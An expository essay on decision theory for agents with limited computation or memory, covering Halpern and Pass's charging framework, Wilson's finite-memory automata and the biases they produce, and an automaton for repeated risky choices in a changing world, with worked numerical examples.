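# Halpern, Pass and Seeman's Decision Theory for Agents with Limited Computation

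## Two ways to model an agent with limited computation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard version, expected-utility theory, goes back in its modern form to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The agent gives each possible condition of the world a probability and each outcome a number, its utility, then takes the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory leaves out the time and effort these calculations take. In practice, the probabilities and utilities may be hard to calculate, and even an agent that has both can spend longer looking for the best act than the act is worth.

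The complaint is as old as Savage's book. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good observed that an otherwise worse method can be the better choice once the effort of calculation is counted. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with an agent that has only the computing powers of real organisms. Savage saw the problem too. In a 1967 draft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to compute the digit, because it follows from things the person already knows, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

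A resource-bounded agent has limited computing time, memory or other means of reasoning. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2014), a review in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the Cornell computer scientists Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman argue that a rational agent would show some apparent biases if computing lowered its utility or if its memory were limited. Most of their material comes from earlier work. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2010), Halpern and Pass assumed that computing lowers the agent's utility, and they derived the first-impression bias (giving early evidence more weight than later evidence of equal strength) from a small loss of utility for reading. For agents with little memory, the review draws on a 2002 manuscript by Andrea Wilson about judging a fact that doesn't change, and on a 2012 paper by Halpern, Pass and Seeman about acting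 in a changing world.

Both approaches model the agent as a machine. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an algorithm, follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape that never runs out, so its memory is unlimited. A finite automaton has no tape, only a fixed, finite number of memory states. It moves between these states as inputs arrive, and its current state is all it retains of the past. If some of the moves are random, the automaton is probabilistic.

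Tit for tat, a well-known strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, needs only two memory states. In each round of this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they lose 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player loses 5. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. As an automaton, it cooperates in one state and defects in the other. The opponent's latest move alone determines the next state, so the automaton cannot count rounds.

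Counting matters because, in standard theory, both players defect in every round if they know how many rounds there will be. Each gains by defecting in the last round, when no one can retaliate, so each also gains by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Two economists avoided this conclusion in different ways, and their methods became the two traditions that the 2014 review adopts from game theory. In 1985, Abraham Neyman capped the number of memory states and showed that automata under such a cap can sustain cooperation. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let players choose any automaton but made their utility depend on its number of memory states as well as on the moves it makes.

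In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) charge players for memory and discount later payoffs. They find that it is then an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat in long enough games. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2. If payoffs shrink by a tenth each round, a gain of 2 in round 50 is worth about 0.01 at the start, so the deviation is not worthwhile if the charge for the memory needed to count to 50 is larger than that. By contrast, Neyman's approach yields equilibria that use complicated strategies and large automata.

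The two approaches are more similar than they appear. Halpern and colleagues remark that a suitable penalty on the number of memory states will lead an agent to choose a particular automaton with N states. The simplest such penalty is zero up to N states and prohibitively large above that, which is equivalent to a cap of N. Halpern and colleagues advise choosing between the approaches according to whether the penalty or the details of the algorithm are more interesting in the case at hand.

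### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass kept Rubinstein's idea of penalizing complexity but let the agent choose a Turing machine instead of an automaton. The penalty depends on the input as well as the machine, since the same machine can be quick on one input and slow on another. It is set by a complexity function, which may measure running time, memory, program size, or even how hard the algorithm is to think of.

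Formally, the agent faces a set of states of nature *s* (facts it does not observe and on which its payoff depends), a set of inputs *t*, a set of actions, a probability distribution Pr over pairs of state of nature and input, and a set of machines. Write O(M, s, t) for the output of machine M on input *t* in state of nature *s*, and C(M, s, t) for its complexity there. The utility function *u* takes the state of nature, the input, the action and the complexity, and the expected utility of choosing M is

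Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

summed over all states of nature and inputs. The agent chooses the machine for which this sum is largest. The formula alone rules out very little. As Halpern and Pass acknowledge in *Algorithmic Rationality*, a high enough cost on all the alternatives will make any computable strategy come out best, so an explanation of this kind is only as good as the particular cost it assumes.

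Their standard example is a test for prime numbers. In the informal version, the agent sees a number and either says whether it is prime or passes. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Most people without a computer would pass on a long number. In the formal version, the input is a whole number below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). A right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and a machine loses 10 if it does not finish within 2^20 steps (about a million).

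A machine that tries every possible divisor up to the square root of the input is never wrong. But for a large prime it has up to a million divisors to try, each taking many steps, so it overruns and nets 10 − 10 = 0. A second machine does the same divisions but stops just before the deadline and passes. It nets 1 on those inputs and does as well as the first machine on all the others, so the agent should prefer it even though it sometimes gives up. The agent may also be unsure how fast a machine is. If it is certain that M answers correctly but gives only probability 2/3 to M's finishing in time, M is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, far more than the 1 from passing.

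The formal version doesn't specify the payoff for a wrong answer, which affects how much a better algorithm is worth. Halpern and Pass suppose that primes and non-primes are equally likely, and estimate that the agent's best machine is then unlikely to be worth much more than 1, so learning of a fast and infallible algorithm would be worth close to 9. But a machine that always prints "prime" would be right half the time. Unless the payoff for a wrong answer is −8 or lower, this machine does better than passing, and learning of the algorithm is worth less than they say. The informal version avoids this problem because a wrong answer loses $1,000.

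Standard probability theory gives "1,000,001 is prime" a probability of zero, because the number is necessarily composite (it is 101 × 9,901). An agent with that probability would not need a test, since a machine that just prints "not prime" and halts is both right and fast. To represent an agent that does not know the answer, the framework includes states of nature in which 1,000,001 counts as prime, and others in which a machine halts sooner than it really does. Philosophers call these "impossible" possible worlds. An agent believes that M is right with probability 2/3 if it assigns a total probability of 2/3 to the states of nature in which M's output matches the answer that holds there.

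Making the agent commit to a machine before it sees the number would rule out the lucky one-line answer, and Halpern and Pass mostly assumed this in their work on games. But the agent could still be wrong about running times, which are also mathematical facts. Allowing impossible states of nature deals with both problems, and it lets Savage's bettor give each candidate for the digit of π a probability of 1/10. However, the agent's beliefs no longer have to obey logic, and the framework has no rule for how much weight to give an impossible state.

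Charging for computation also gives value to some information that the standard calculation treats as worthless. Suppose a safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and the safe has a 40-digit binary combination. How much should the agent pay to learn the first 20 digits? The value of information is ordinarily the rise in expected utility that comes from updating one's probabilities and then choosing again. The 20 digits leave every candidate for the secret at probability 1/1,000, so on this definition they are worth nothing. Yet they cut the combinations left to try from 2^40 to 2^20. Halpern and Pass work the case through with machines that halt within 2^20 steps and test one combination per step. Without the digits such a machine opens the safe with probability 2^−20, which makes the attempt worth about 95 cents. With them it is sure to succeed,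 so the digits are worth almost the full million. (The machines here face a fixed limit on steps and pay no price below it, so the example suits the capping approach equally well.)

Accounting for computation can also lower the value of a conversation. Suppose an agent earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, and an informant sends it the product of two large primes, promising to reveal the number if the agent can factor the product. If computing didn't reduce its utility, the agent would factor the product and gain 99 in expected utility over a blind guess. If factoring reduces its utility by more than the prize adds, the conversation is worth nothing.

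### Bounded optimality and computational rationality

Russell and Subramanian had already moved from choosing acts to choosing programs in artificial intelligence. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they sought a definition of rationality that a real machine could satisfy. Perfect rationality requires the best act at every moment, which no program can manage in a complex environment. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They also considered letting the agent choose the best calculation before each decision, but objected that this choice takes time too and is often harder than the original problem. They proposed bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only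 finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score under tournament rules and is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which one.

Russell and Subramanian count Neyman's theorem as a result of this kind, with the bound on memory instead of speed. They state that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. They also consider both limits on computation and penalties for using it. In one example, three decision procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. Under a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, so a six-second limit selects the one with quality 0.5. Under a fixed penalty per second, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after the penalty is subtracted.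 At 0.05 per second, that is the slowest procedure, leaving 0.35.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) applied bounded optimality to psychology in *Computational Rationality*, published in the same journal issue as the paper by Halpern and colleagues. Computational rationality is a research programme that explains behaviour as the best achievable under limits on computation. The theorist specifies a machine, an environment and a utility function, derives the best program, and compares its behaviour with what people do. In one example, people respond aloud to a tone and by hand to a visual pattern, with points for speed and a penalty for answering in the wrong order. Lewis and colleagues derived the best program for a machine that can select only one response at a time and for one that can select several at once. Both programs produced the behaviour that psychologists had taken as a sign that people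 can select only one response at a time, so that behaviour alone is poor evidence for such a limit.

All three approaches optimize over programs, but they differ in where the limits come from. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) point out in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, their introduction to the issue, that Halpern and his co-authors start from the general theory of computation, while the other contributors start from facts about neurons, memory, experience or natural selection. The approaches also define utility differently. For Russell and Subramanian, as for Lewis and colleagues, utility depends on what happens in the world, so slow thinking hurts only because the agent then acts late or badly. In the charging framework, the agent can dislike the computation itself. The approaches also differ in whose probabilities count. Bounded optimality depends on how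 a program really performs, whereas the agent in the charging framework relies on its own beliefs about machines, which may be false.

Later work in cognitive science is mostly called resource rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) presents human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length treatment. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as putting the cost of cognitive resources explicitly into the agent's utility function, which is the charging approach again. The philosopher Thomas Icard, who had proposed a "boundedly rational analysis" of inference in his 2014 dissertation, treats the theory in his 2025 tutorial *Resource Rationality* as both a standard for assessing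 decisions and a source of hypotheses about how the mind works. The 2014 review uses its models in both ways when it calls a bias rational and explains the bias by that rationality. In AI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) cites the review among work linking open problems in the foundations of reasoning and decision.

### The cost of finding the best machine

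The charging framework does not charge the agent for finding the best machine, though this search is itself a computation. If it did, the agent would need a method for searching among machines, choosing that method would also incur a charge, and the regress would have no obvious end. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd made a related point in 1999. As Howes and colleagues report it, they held that optimization is computationally intractable and that optimizing under constraints does not solve this problem.

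One reply is that the agent needs only beliefs about how fast and how accurate each machine is, perhaps drawn from experience. It can then choose the machine that looks best without running or analysing every candidate. Halpern and Pass say openly in *Algorithmic Rationality* that their model leaves out the effort of discovering which machine is best. They intend the model for players with enough experience, or enough theory, to know how the machines behave.

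In the closing pages of their 2010 paper, Halpern and Pass concede that working out the probability that a machine will halt within 10,000 steps takes computation, and that working out utilities may take it too. Even if the beliefs an agent already holds need no computation, the agent still has to calculate each machine's expected utility and compare the results, over a set of machines that may be infinite and have no best member. Halpern and Pass suggest letting the machines compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions, perhaps starting from a set of probabilities and narrowing it down. But an agent without a single probability and utility has no single expected utility to maximize, and they grant that the meaning of "optimal choice" would then need rethinking. The first reply therefore stops the regress by assumption, which is reasonable for someone choosing between two familiar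 methods but much less so for someone facing a new problem.

Lewis and colleagues instead separate the work of finding a program from the work of running it, and the agent does only the second. Evolution, learning or instruction may have supplied the program. The theorist does the optimizing, to establish how well an agent with these limits could do. The 2010 concession is less of a problem here, since the theorist can take as long as the calculation needs. But the optimum is then no longer advice that the agent could follow, and whether any process has brought real people near it becomes an empirical question.

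This second reply doesn't fit the charging framework very well either, because the probabilities in that framework are the agent's own and may be mistaken. If the theorist uses the true running times and true answers instead, impossible states of nature are no longer needed and the model becomes bounded optimality again. If the theorist keeps the agent's beliefs, the theorist has to explain how the agent computed them, and Halpern and Pass don't charge for that computation. Finite automata are an easier case, because the theorist looks for a good automaton with a given number of memory states and the agent only has to follow a short table of moves.

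## Judging a fixed fact from noisy evidence

Halpern and Pass, whose agents lose utility by computing, and Wilson, whose agents have limited memory, studied nearly the same problem. The state of nature is a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The agent receives signals, which are pieces of evidence about the bit. Each signal independently matches the bit with a fixed probability above one half, and at some point the agent has to guess the bit. A juror weighing testimony and a scientist testing a theory are in roughly this position.

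The order of the signals doesn't matter to an agent with no computational limits. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.7. A signal of 1 is then 7/3 times as likely when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on 1 by 7/3 for every 1 and divides them by 7/3 for every 0. After *a* ones and *b* zeros, the odds have been multiplied by (7/3)^(a−b), so the agent only needs to track the difference between the two counts.

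This rules out the first-impression bias. It also limits belief polarization, in which two agents with different starting beliefs see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Two Bayesians may still disagree if the evidence is too weak to overturn either starting belief, but every signal moves both in the same direction.

### Paying for each signal

Halpern and Pass subtract *c* from the agent's utility for each signal it reads, to represent the effort of following a newspaper article or a film. After *m* signals, a right guess has utility 1 − *mc* and a wrong one has utility −*mc*. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, the chance that the majority of *m* signals is wrong shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. Eventually another signal would raise the chance of guessing right by less than *c*, so the agent ignores further evidence.

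Halpern, Pass and Seeman omit the details, but an example is easy to work out. Let *c* be 0.02, and suppose first that the agent fixes the number of signals in advance and follows the majority. One signal gives a net payoff of 0.680, three give 0.724, five give 0.737 and seven give 0.734. Going from five to seven raises the chance of a right guess by 0.037, from 0.837 to 0.874, but the two extra signals subtract 0.04 from the payoff. So the agent reads five signals and disregards the rest.

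The agent does better if it decides after each signal whether to read another. If it stops as soon as one answer leads the other by *k* signals, its guess is right with probability P = 1/(1 + (3/7)^k). The lead moves toward the truth by 0.4 per signal on average, so the agent reads an average of k(2P − 1)/0.4 signals. It nets 0.776 with a required lead of two, 0.799 with three and 0.780 with four. The best rule is to stop at a lead of three, which takes about 6.4 signals on average and gives the right answer 92.7% of the time. This is a simple case of an old statistical problem named after Abraham Wald, in which the agent gives up some utility for each further observation and stops once it is sufficiently certain (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024, *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice*).

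The order of the signals now matters. If the signals are three 0s followed by five 1s, the agent stops at the third 0 and guesses 0. If they come in reverse order, it stops at the third 1 and guesses 1.

Polarization follows from the same rule. Suppose two agents start one signal away from even, one with a lead of one for 0 and the other with a lead of one for 1, and both face the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first agent reaches a lead of three for 0 after two signals, stops, and answers 0. The second agent moves to a lead of one for 0 after two signals, then reaches a lead of three for 1 after the four ones, and answers 1. Each is 92.7% sure of its answer. If the first agent had read all six signals, it would have ended up leaning toward 1. Fixing the sample size in advance would prevent this effect, because both agents would read the same signals and move in the same direction. Halpern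 and Pass refer to a fixed number of signals when they derive the first-impression bias, but their argument for polarization depends on the rule that stops at a level of confidence.

This is probably not the bias that psychologists describe. The agent gives equal weight to every signal it reads and no weight to signals it hasn't read, so its confidence is right for the evidence it has taken in. An observer who assumes that the agent read everything will think it gives early evidence too much weight, when in fact it sensibly stopped reading to save effort. Psychologists usually make a stronger claim. Matthew Rabin, an economist whose survey both papers cite, gives the example of a teacher who takes a student's odd answer as creative or as stupid depending on what the teacher already thinks of the student. The effort of reading can explain why people stop paying attention, but it doesn't explain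 why they would misread evidence that, like this teacher, they have already read.

The size of the effect also depends on *c*. At 0.001 per signal, the agent waits for a lead of seven and is wrong less than 0.3% of the time, so its first impressions are nearly always right. Above 0.2, it guesses without reading any signals.

Halpern and Pass explain the status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has, in a similar way. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser had found that older Harvard professors, already enrolled in a health plan, chose a new plan much less often than newly arrived professors did. One of their explanations was that comparing plans takes effort. In the model, analysing an alternative lowers the agent's utility, and the agent can choose only its present plan, which it knows from experience, or an alternative it has analysed. If the present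 plan is good enough, analysing the others is not worthwhile. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was sometimes stronger when there were more options. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this by adding a loss of utility for starting any analysis, which is larger when there are more options, though they chose this loss to fit the finding.

### Remembering with a few memory states

Wilson (2003) models an agent that can read every signal without losing utility but has little memory. The paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, is a revision of the 2002 manuscript. Each round, the process ends with a small probability η. When it ends, the agent chooses an action and gets a payoff of 1 if the action matches the state of nature and 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise another signal arrives. The agent is a finite automaton with N memory states, so it cannot count signals or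 rounds. Wilson looks for the best automaton when η is close to zero and the agent can expect many signals.

Halpern and colleagues call the two states of nature G and B and number the memory states 0 to N − 1. The best automaton arranges its memory states in a line, from greatest confidence in G at state 0 to greatest confidence in B at state N − 1. It starts in the middle and moves down one state on a signal for G and up one state on a signal for B. At either end, it responds to a contrary signal by moving only with a small probability δ.

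An example with five memory states and signals that are right 70% of the time shows why such sticky ends help. Suppose the truth is B. In the long run, the automaton spends (7/3)^4, or about 29.6, times as long in state 4 as in state 0, whatever the value of δ. A guess is right 96.7% of the time from an end state, 84.5% from state 1 or 3, and 50% from state 2. A smaller δ makes guesses more accurate overall because the automaton spends more time in the end states and less in the middle ones.

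| Chance δ of leaving an end state on a contrary signal | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.4% |
| approaching 0 | 3.3% |
| exactly 0 | 15.5% |

The last row is the worst because an automaton that can never leave an end state bases its guess on whichever end it reaches first. With five memory states, a lead of only two signals is enough to reach an end. Wilson points out that never leaving the ends hurts performance as much as having about half as many memory states.

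When the process may stop at any time, the best δ balances two losses. A larger δ makes the automaton spend more time in the middle states, a loss proportional to δ, while a smaller one leaves early mistakes uncorrected for longer, a loss proportional to η/δ. The best δ is therefore proportional to the square root of η. Wilson (2014), in *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"*, restates this result from the published article, including the constant. In the five-state example, the best δ satisfies δ² ≈ 2η. If the process lasts 5,000 rounds on average, the automaton should leave an end state on about one contrary signal in 50, and it will be wrong a little under 4% of the time.

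Sticky ends are much older than Wilson's paper. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, had worked out the smallest long-run error that any automaton with a given number of memory states can reach. Let R be the ratio between the largest and smallest values of a signal's likelihood under G divided by its likelihood under B. If the two states of nature are equally probable to begin with, the smallest error is

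1/(1 + R^((N−1)/2)).

With 70% signals R is (7/3)², or about 5.4, and the formula gives 3.3% for five memory states, the same limit as Wilson's.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain why no automaton can do better. If the memory states are ranked by how strongly being in them points to G, neighbouring states can differ by at most a factor of R, because one signal can carry only so much information. The two ends can therefore differ by at most R^(N−1). The agent does best by dividing that range evenly, so that each end supports its own answer with odds of R^((N−1)/2). Hellman and Cover found that the same sticky line of memory states could get arbitrarily close to this limit, but that in general no automaton attains it, because shrinking δ always helps until δ reaches zero, as the table shows. With Wilson's chance of stopping, a best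 automaton does exist.

The formula also explains why, in both results, the best automaton ignores all but the two most informative signals. Suppose there are four signals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under G and the reverse under B. If the automaton moves down on either of the first two and up on either of the last two, it is in effect using signals that are right 70% of the time, and its error with five memory states is 3.3%. If it reacts only to the first and the last, each move rests on evidence that is four times as likely under one state of nature as under the other, and the error falls to 0.4%. Ignoring half the evidence does almost no harm when much more is coming, but Wilson notes that it would be a bad policy for an agent that expects to decide soon.

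### How sticky memory produces the biases

An automaton that is nearly optimal over thousands of signals can be slow to respond to new evidence over a dozen. Suppose the five-state automaton starts in the middle, δ is 0.02, and two signals for B move it to state 4. If ten signals for G follow, the probability that it is still in state 4 is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A Bayesian who had seen the same twelve signals would be 99.9% sure of G.

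The automaton has no record that ten contrary signals have arrived, because evidence that doesn't change its memory state isn't stored. Each time, it can combine only the odds of 29.6 to 1 associated with state 4 and one new contrary signal, which gives odds of 12.7 to 1. State 3 is associated with odds of 5.4 to 1. In ratio terms, 12.7 is exactly halfway between 5.4 and 29.6, so neither state is a better record of what the agent now knows. Wilson proves that the agent is indifferent here between staying in state 4 and leaving it. More generally, an agent following the best automaton never has reason to depart from it partway through. The published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (*Econometrica*, 2014), builds on this idea by treating the problem as a game in which a new player runs each memory state in each period.

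The bias towards first impressions is temporary. Wilson compares sequences that begin with a block of identical signals to those that end with one. The block has more effect at the beginning if the sequence is short, but more at the end if it is long enough. In the example, an automaton at the wrong end takes about 127 signals on average to reach the correct end, which is a short time if the process lasts thousands of rounds.

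Wilson's agent is also badly calibrated at first. One signal for B moves it from even odds to the 84.5% assigned to state 3, when the signal justifies only 70%. After a long run of evidence it is underconfident, because its confidence can never rise above 96.7%. Halpern and Pass's agent makes neither mistake. The probability that Wilson's agent attaches to each memory state is still correct as an average over all the times the automaton is in that state. For example, B is true 84.5% of the time when the automaton is in state 3. But most of those times come late in the process, and the agent can't tell when it is still early.

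Halpern and colleagues illustrate polarization with two five-state automata when the truth is B. The first starts in state 1 and the second in state 2. A signal for G comes first and moves them to states 0 and 1, and then the evidence turns toward B. Three signals for B take the second automaton to state 4, while the first very probably stays in state 0. The first therefore decides for G and the second for B. (The review has these decisions the wrong way round, although its own description makes state 0 the one most favourable to G.)

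Wilson's own example is more striking because the evidence as a whole favours neither side. It is modelled on a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. In the model, one agent starts in state 1 and the other in state 3, and both read two reports on each side. If the reports come in the order G, B, B, G, the first agent goes to state 0 and the second goes to 2, back to 3, then to 4. Both stay in the end states they reach. Of the six possible orders, two send the agents to opposite ends, and the other four send one agent to an end and return the other to its starting state.

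Wilson's model is closer to the experiment than the charging model, because its agents read every report and identify each one correctly, while the charging model would require the students to have stopped reading. But the experimenters thought that people interpret evidence against their beliefs in ways that protect those beliefs, whereas Wilson's agents understand the contrary report and fail to record it.

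### Stopping compared with sticking

The rule of stopping at a lead of three can be written as a finite automaton with seven memory states, one for each lead from three one way to three the other. Once it reaches either end state, it never leaves. Its error is 7.3%, as Wilson's formula gives for seven memory states when the agent cannot leave the ends. If reading evidence carried no penalty, an agent with seven memory states would do better to leave the ends occasionally, and its error could fall to about 0.6%. Over a short sequence, the two agents would be hard to tell apart.

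The two agents would benefit from different kinds of help. Halpern and Pass's agent has a perfect memory but has stopped reading signals. If it could read the rest without effort, it would update like any Bayesian. Wilson's agent already receives its signals without effort, but a written tally of them would help it. An experimenter could vary the effort of reading and the help with memory separately, which would distinguish the two models better than checking for an order effect.

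Halpern and Pass prefer their own derivation partly because it is simpler. They describe Wilson's analysis as very complex and valid only in the limit as η goes to zero. That is fair, but their derivation is simpler because it assumes that reading lowers the agent's utility, which leads almost directly to an agent that stops reading. Wilson assumes nothing about attention and derives the neglect of evidence from limited memory. Her model also yields more results, including the late shift toward recent evidence and the errors of confidence.

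Wilson's result, however, depends on the automaton having no clock. Berg and colleagues report that if an outside clock tells the agent how many signals have arrived, three memory states are enough to make the error as small as one likes. People usually have some idea of how long they have been considering a question, so their situation differs somewhat from that of Wilson's agent. The automaton also needs a source of randomness so that it can leave its end states only rarely. Hellman and Cover found that, for any fixed number of memory states, there are problems in which every automaton without randomness does hardly better than guessing, while a randomized one is almost always right.

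The result is less sensitive to the assumption that all signals are equally reliable. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose each signal's reliability within known limits. They found that one extra memory state is enough to make up for not knowing the reliability in advance, in the sense that their automaton with N + 1 states does at least as well against the adversary as any automaton with N states could.

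But limited memory doesn't produce order effects by itself. In the basic model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the agent remembers a few past experiences at random and forms its beliefs anew from them. Only the number of times it recalls each experience matters, so early and late evidence count equally. Wilson's agent favours early evidence because it keeps a running judgement and discards the evidence behind it. Whether people keep such a judgement when they receive a stream of signals has to be tested in laboratory experiments.

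## Choosing again and again in a changing world

In *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012) designed a finite automaton for making repeated choices in a changing world. For example, a commuter chooses a route every morning, and a road that was clear last month may be jammed now. Wilson's agent, by contrast, makes one decision about a fact that never changes.

In their model, the state of nature is either good or bad. In each round it switches with the same small probability π in either direction, so in the long run it is good half the time. The agent chooses between a safe act, which has a payoff of 0, and a risky act, which has a payoff of x_G > 0 when nature is good and x_B < 0 when nature is bad. The agent never sees the payoff. After the risky act it receives one of several signals, whose probabilities depend on the state of nature, but after the safe act it receives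 no signal. The agent aims for the highest average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds.

An agent that plays safe can't tell when things have improved, just as someone who has switched to the train no longer sees the traffic. Investing in the stock market, one of the paper's examples, fits less well, because anyone can look up a share price without owning the share.

### How the automaton works

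The automaton has memory states numbered 0 to N. It takes the safe act in state 0 and the risky act in every other state. In each round that it is in state 0, it moves to state 1 with probability p_exp, the exploration probability. It treats some signals as positive and others as negative, and ignores the rest. A positive signal moves it up one state with probability r_u, unless it is already in state N. A negative signal moves it down one state with probability r_d, so enough negative signals return it to state 0 and the safe act.

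The probabilities r_u and r_d correct for cases where one kind of signal is more common than the other whatever the state of nature. Suppose positive signals have probability 0.6 when nature is good and 0.5 when it is bad, while negative signals have probability 0.3 when nature is good and 0.4 when it is bad. An automaton that responded to every signal would climb in both cases and rarely stop taking risks. If it responds to only 70% of positive signals, it still climbs when nature is good (0.42 against 0.3) but descends when nature is bad (0.35 against 0.4).

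The automaton explores at random because it has only one safe memory state and can't count the rounds it has spent there. An agent with unlimited memory could wait a set number of rounds before exploring. If π is 0.001 and nature was certainly bad when the agent stopped, the probability that nature is good is 9% after 100 rounds and 32% after 500. The automaton instead explores with a constant probability p_exp each round, so it waits 1/p_exp rounds on average.

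Halpern and colleagues reject Wilson's end states, which the automaton rarely leaves, for a changing world because the agent has to notice fairly quickly when nature turns bad. Suppose negative signals have probability 0.4 when nature is bad. An automaton that always responds to them leaves state N after 2.5 rounds on average, while one that responds to only one in 50 stays for an average of 125 rounds and loses money in each.

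### Why it can do nearly as well as an informed agent

An agent that knew the state of nature in every round would take the risky act in good rounds and the safe act in bad ones, earning an average payoff of x_G/2. Halpern and colleagues let π and p_exp depend on N and prove that the automaton can approach this payoff. If the signals carry some information about the state of nature, and Nπ and π/p_exp both tend to zero as N grows, then some way of sorting the signals and some constants r_u and r_d make the average payoff tend to x_G/2. The theorem requires the world to change less often as the automaton grows, so it doesn't imply that extra memory states always help in a given world.

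In the review's numerical example, the risky act pays 1 or −1, and π is 0.001. The four signals are the same as in the example for Wilson's automaton, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when nature is good and the reverse when it is bad. The automaton again ignores the middle two signals. It always moves up one memory state on the first, which is positive, and down one on the last, which is negative. On average it climbs 0.3 states per round in good periods and descends 0.3 per round in bad ones.

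When nature turns bad, an automaton in state N needs about N/0.3 rounds to reach state 0. A bad period lasts 1/π rounds on average, so the automaton wastes roughly Nπ/0.3 of that period. This is why Nπ has to tend to zero. If N were unlimited and π stayed at 0.001, the automaton would climb about 300 states in a typical good period and then need all of a typical bad period to come back down.

When nature turns good, the automaton is usually in state 0 and waits 1/p_exp rounds on average before it explores. About a quarter of these explorations fail because negative signals send it back to state 0. The wait is short relative to the good period only if p_exp is much larger than π, which is the condition on π/p_exp.

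The review's statement of the theorem includes only these two conditions, but p_exp must also tend to zero. The two conditions allow it to stay fixed at, say, 0.2. The automaton would then explore after five safe rounds on average, and in a bad period each attempt would lead to an average of 3.3 rounds of risky play. It would spend 40% of every bad period taking the risky act, however many memory states it had, and its average payoff would tend to 0.3 instead of 0.5.

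However, p_exp must shrink more slowly than 4^−N. Even in a good period, an unlucky run of negative signals occasionally takes the automaton to state 0, where it has to wait to explore again. In the example, each additional memory state makes this about four times rarer. Setting p_exp to 1/N and π to 1/N² meets all the conditions. The theorem's main point still holds, because the automaton's designer can choose p_exp.

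### How much a few memory states achieve

Halpern and colleagues also simulated the example, using the best p_exp for each number of memory states. The automaton earned more than 0.15 per round with two memory states and more than 0.4 with five. The informed agent earns 0.5. An agent that always plays safe, always takes the risk or chooses at random earns 0 on average.

A short calculation explains the figure for two memory states. Suppose nature changes so rarely that the delays after each change don't matter, and write p for p_exp. In a good period, the automaton moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability p and back with probability 0.1, so it spends p/(p + 0.1) of its time taking the risky act. In a bad period it moves back with probability 0.4, and the share is p/(p + 0.4). The average payoff is therefore

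½ [p/(p + 0.1) − p/(p + 0.4)].

The payoff is largest at p = 0.2, where the automaton takes the risk in two thirds of good rounds and one third of bad ones, and earns 1/6. For larger automata, the same method gives a best payoff of ½(2^N − 1)/(2^N + 1).

| Memory states (N + 1) | Best exploration probability | Average payoff when change is very rare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
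| 4 | 0.038 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.441 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.470 |

Solving the model with π = 0.001 gives about 0.166 for two memory states and 0.41 for five, in line with the simulations. The larger automaton loses more to delay because it explores less often and has further to descend. Its best exploration probability also rises, to nearly 0.03, because exploring more often shortens the wait after nature turns good. Halpern and colleagues found that, from N = 5 upward, the exploration probability that is best for N = 5 does almost as well as the best one for each N.

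Small automata have also done well in a foraging simulation. In one case from *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016), an automaton with two memory states survives 500 rounds about 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a strategy that always plays safe and 86% for one that knows the state of nature.

### The best use of limited memory

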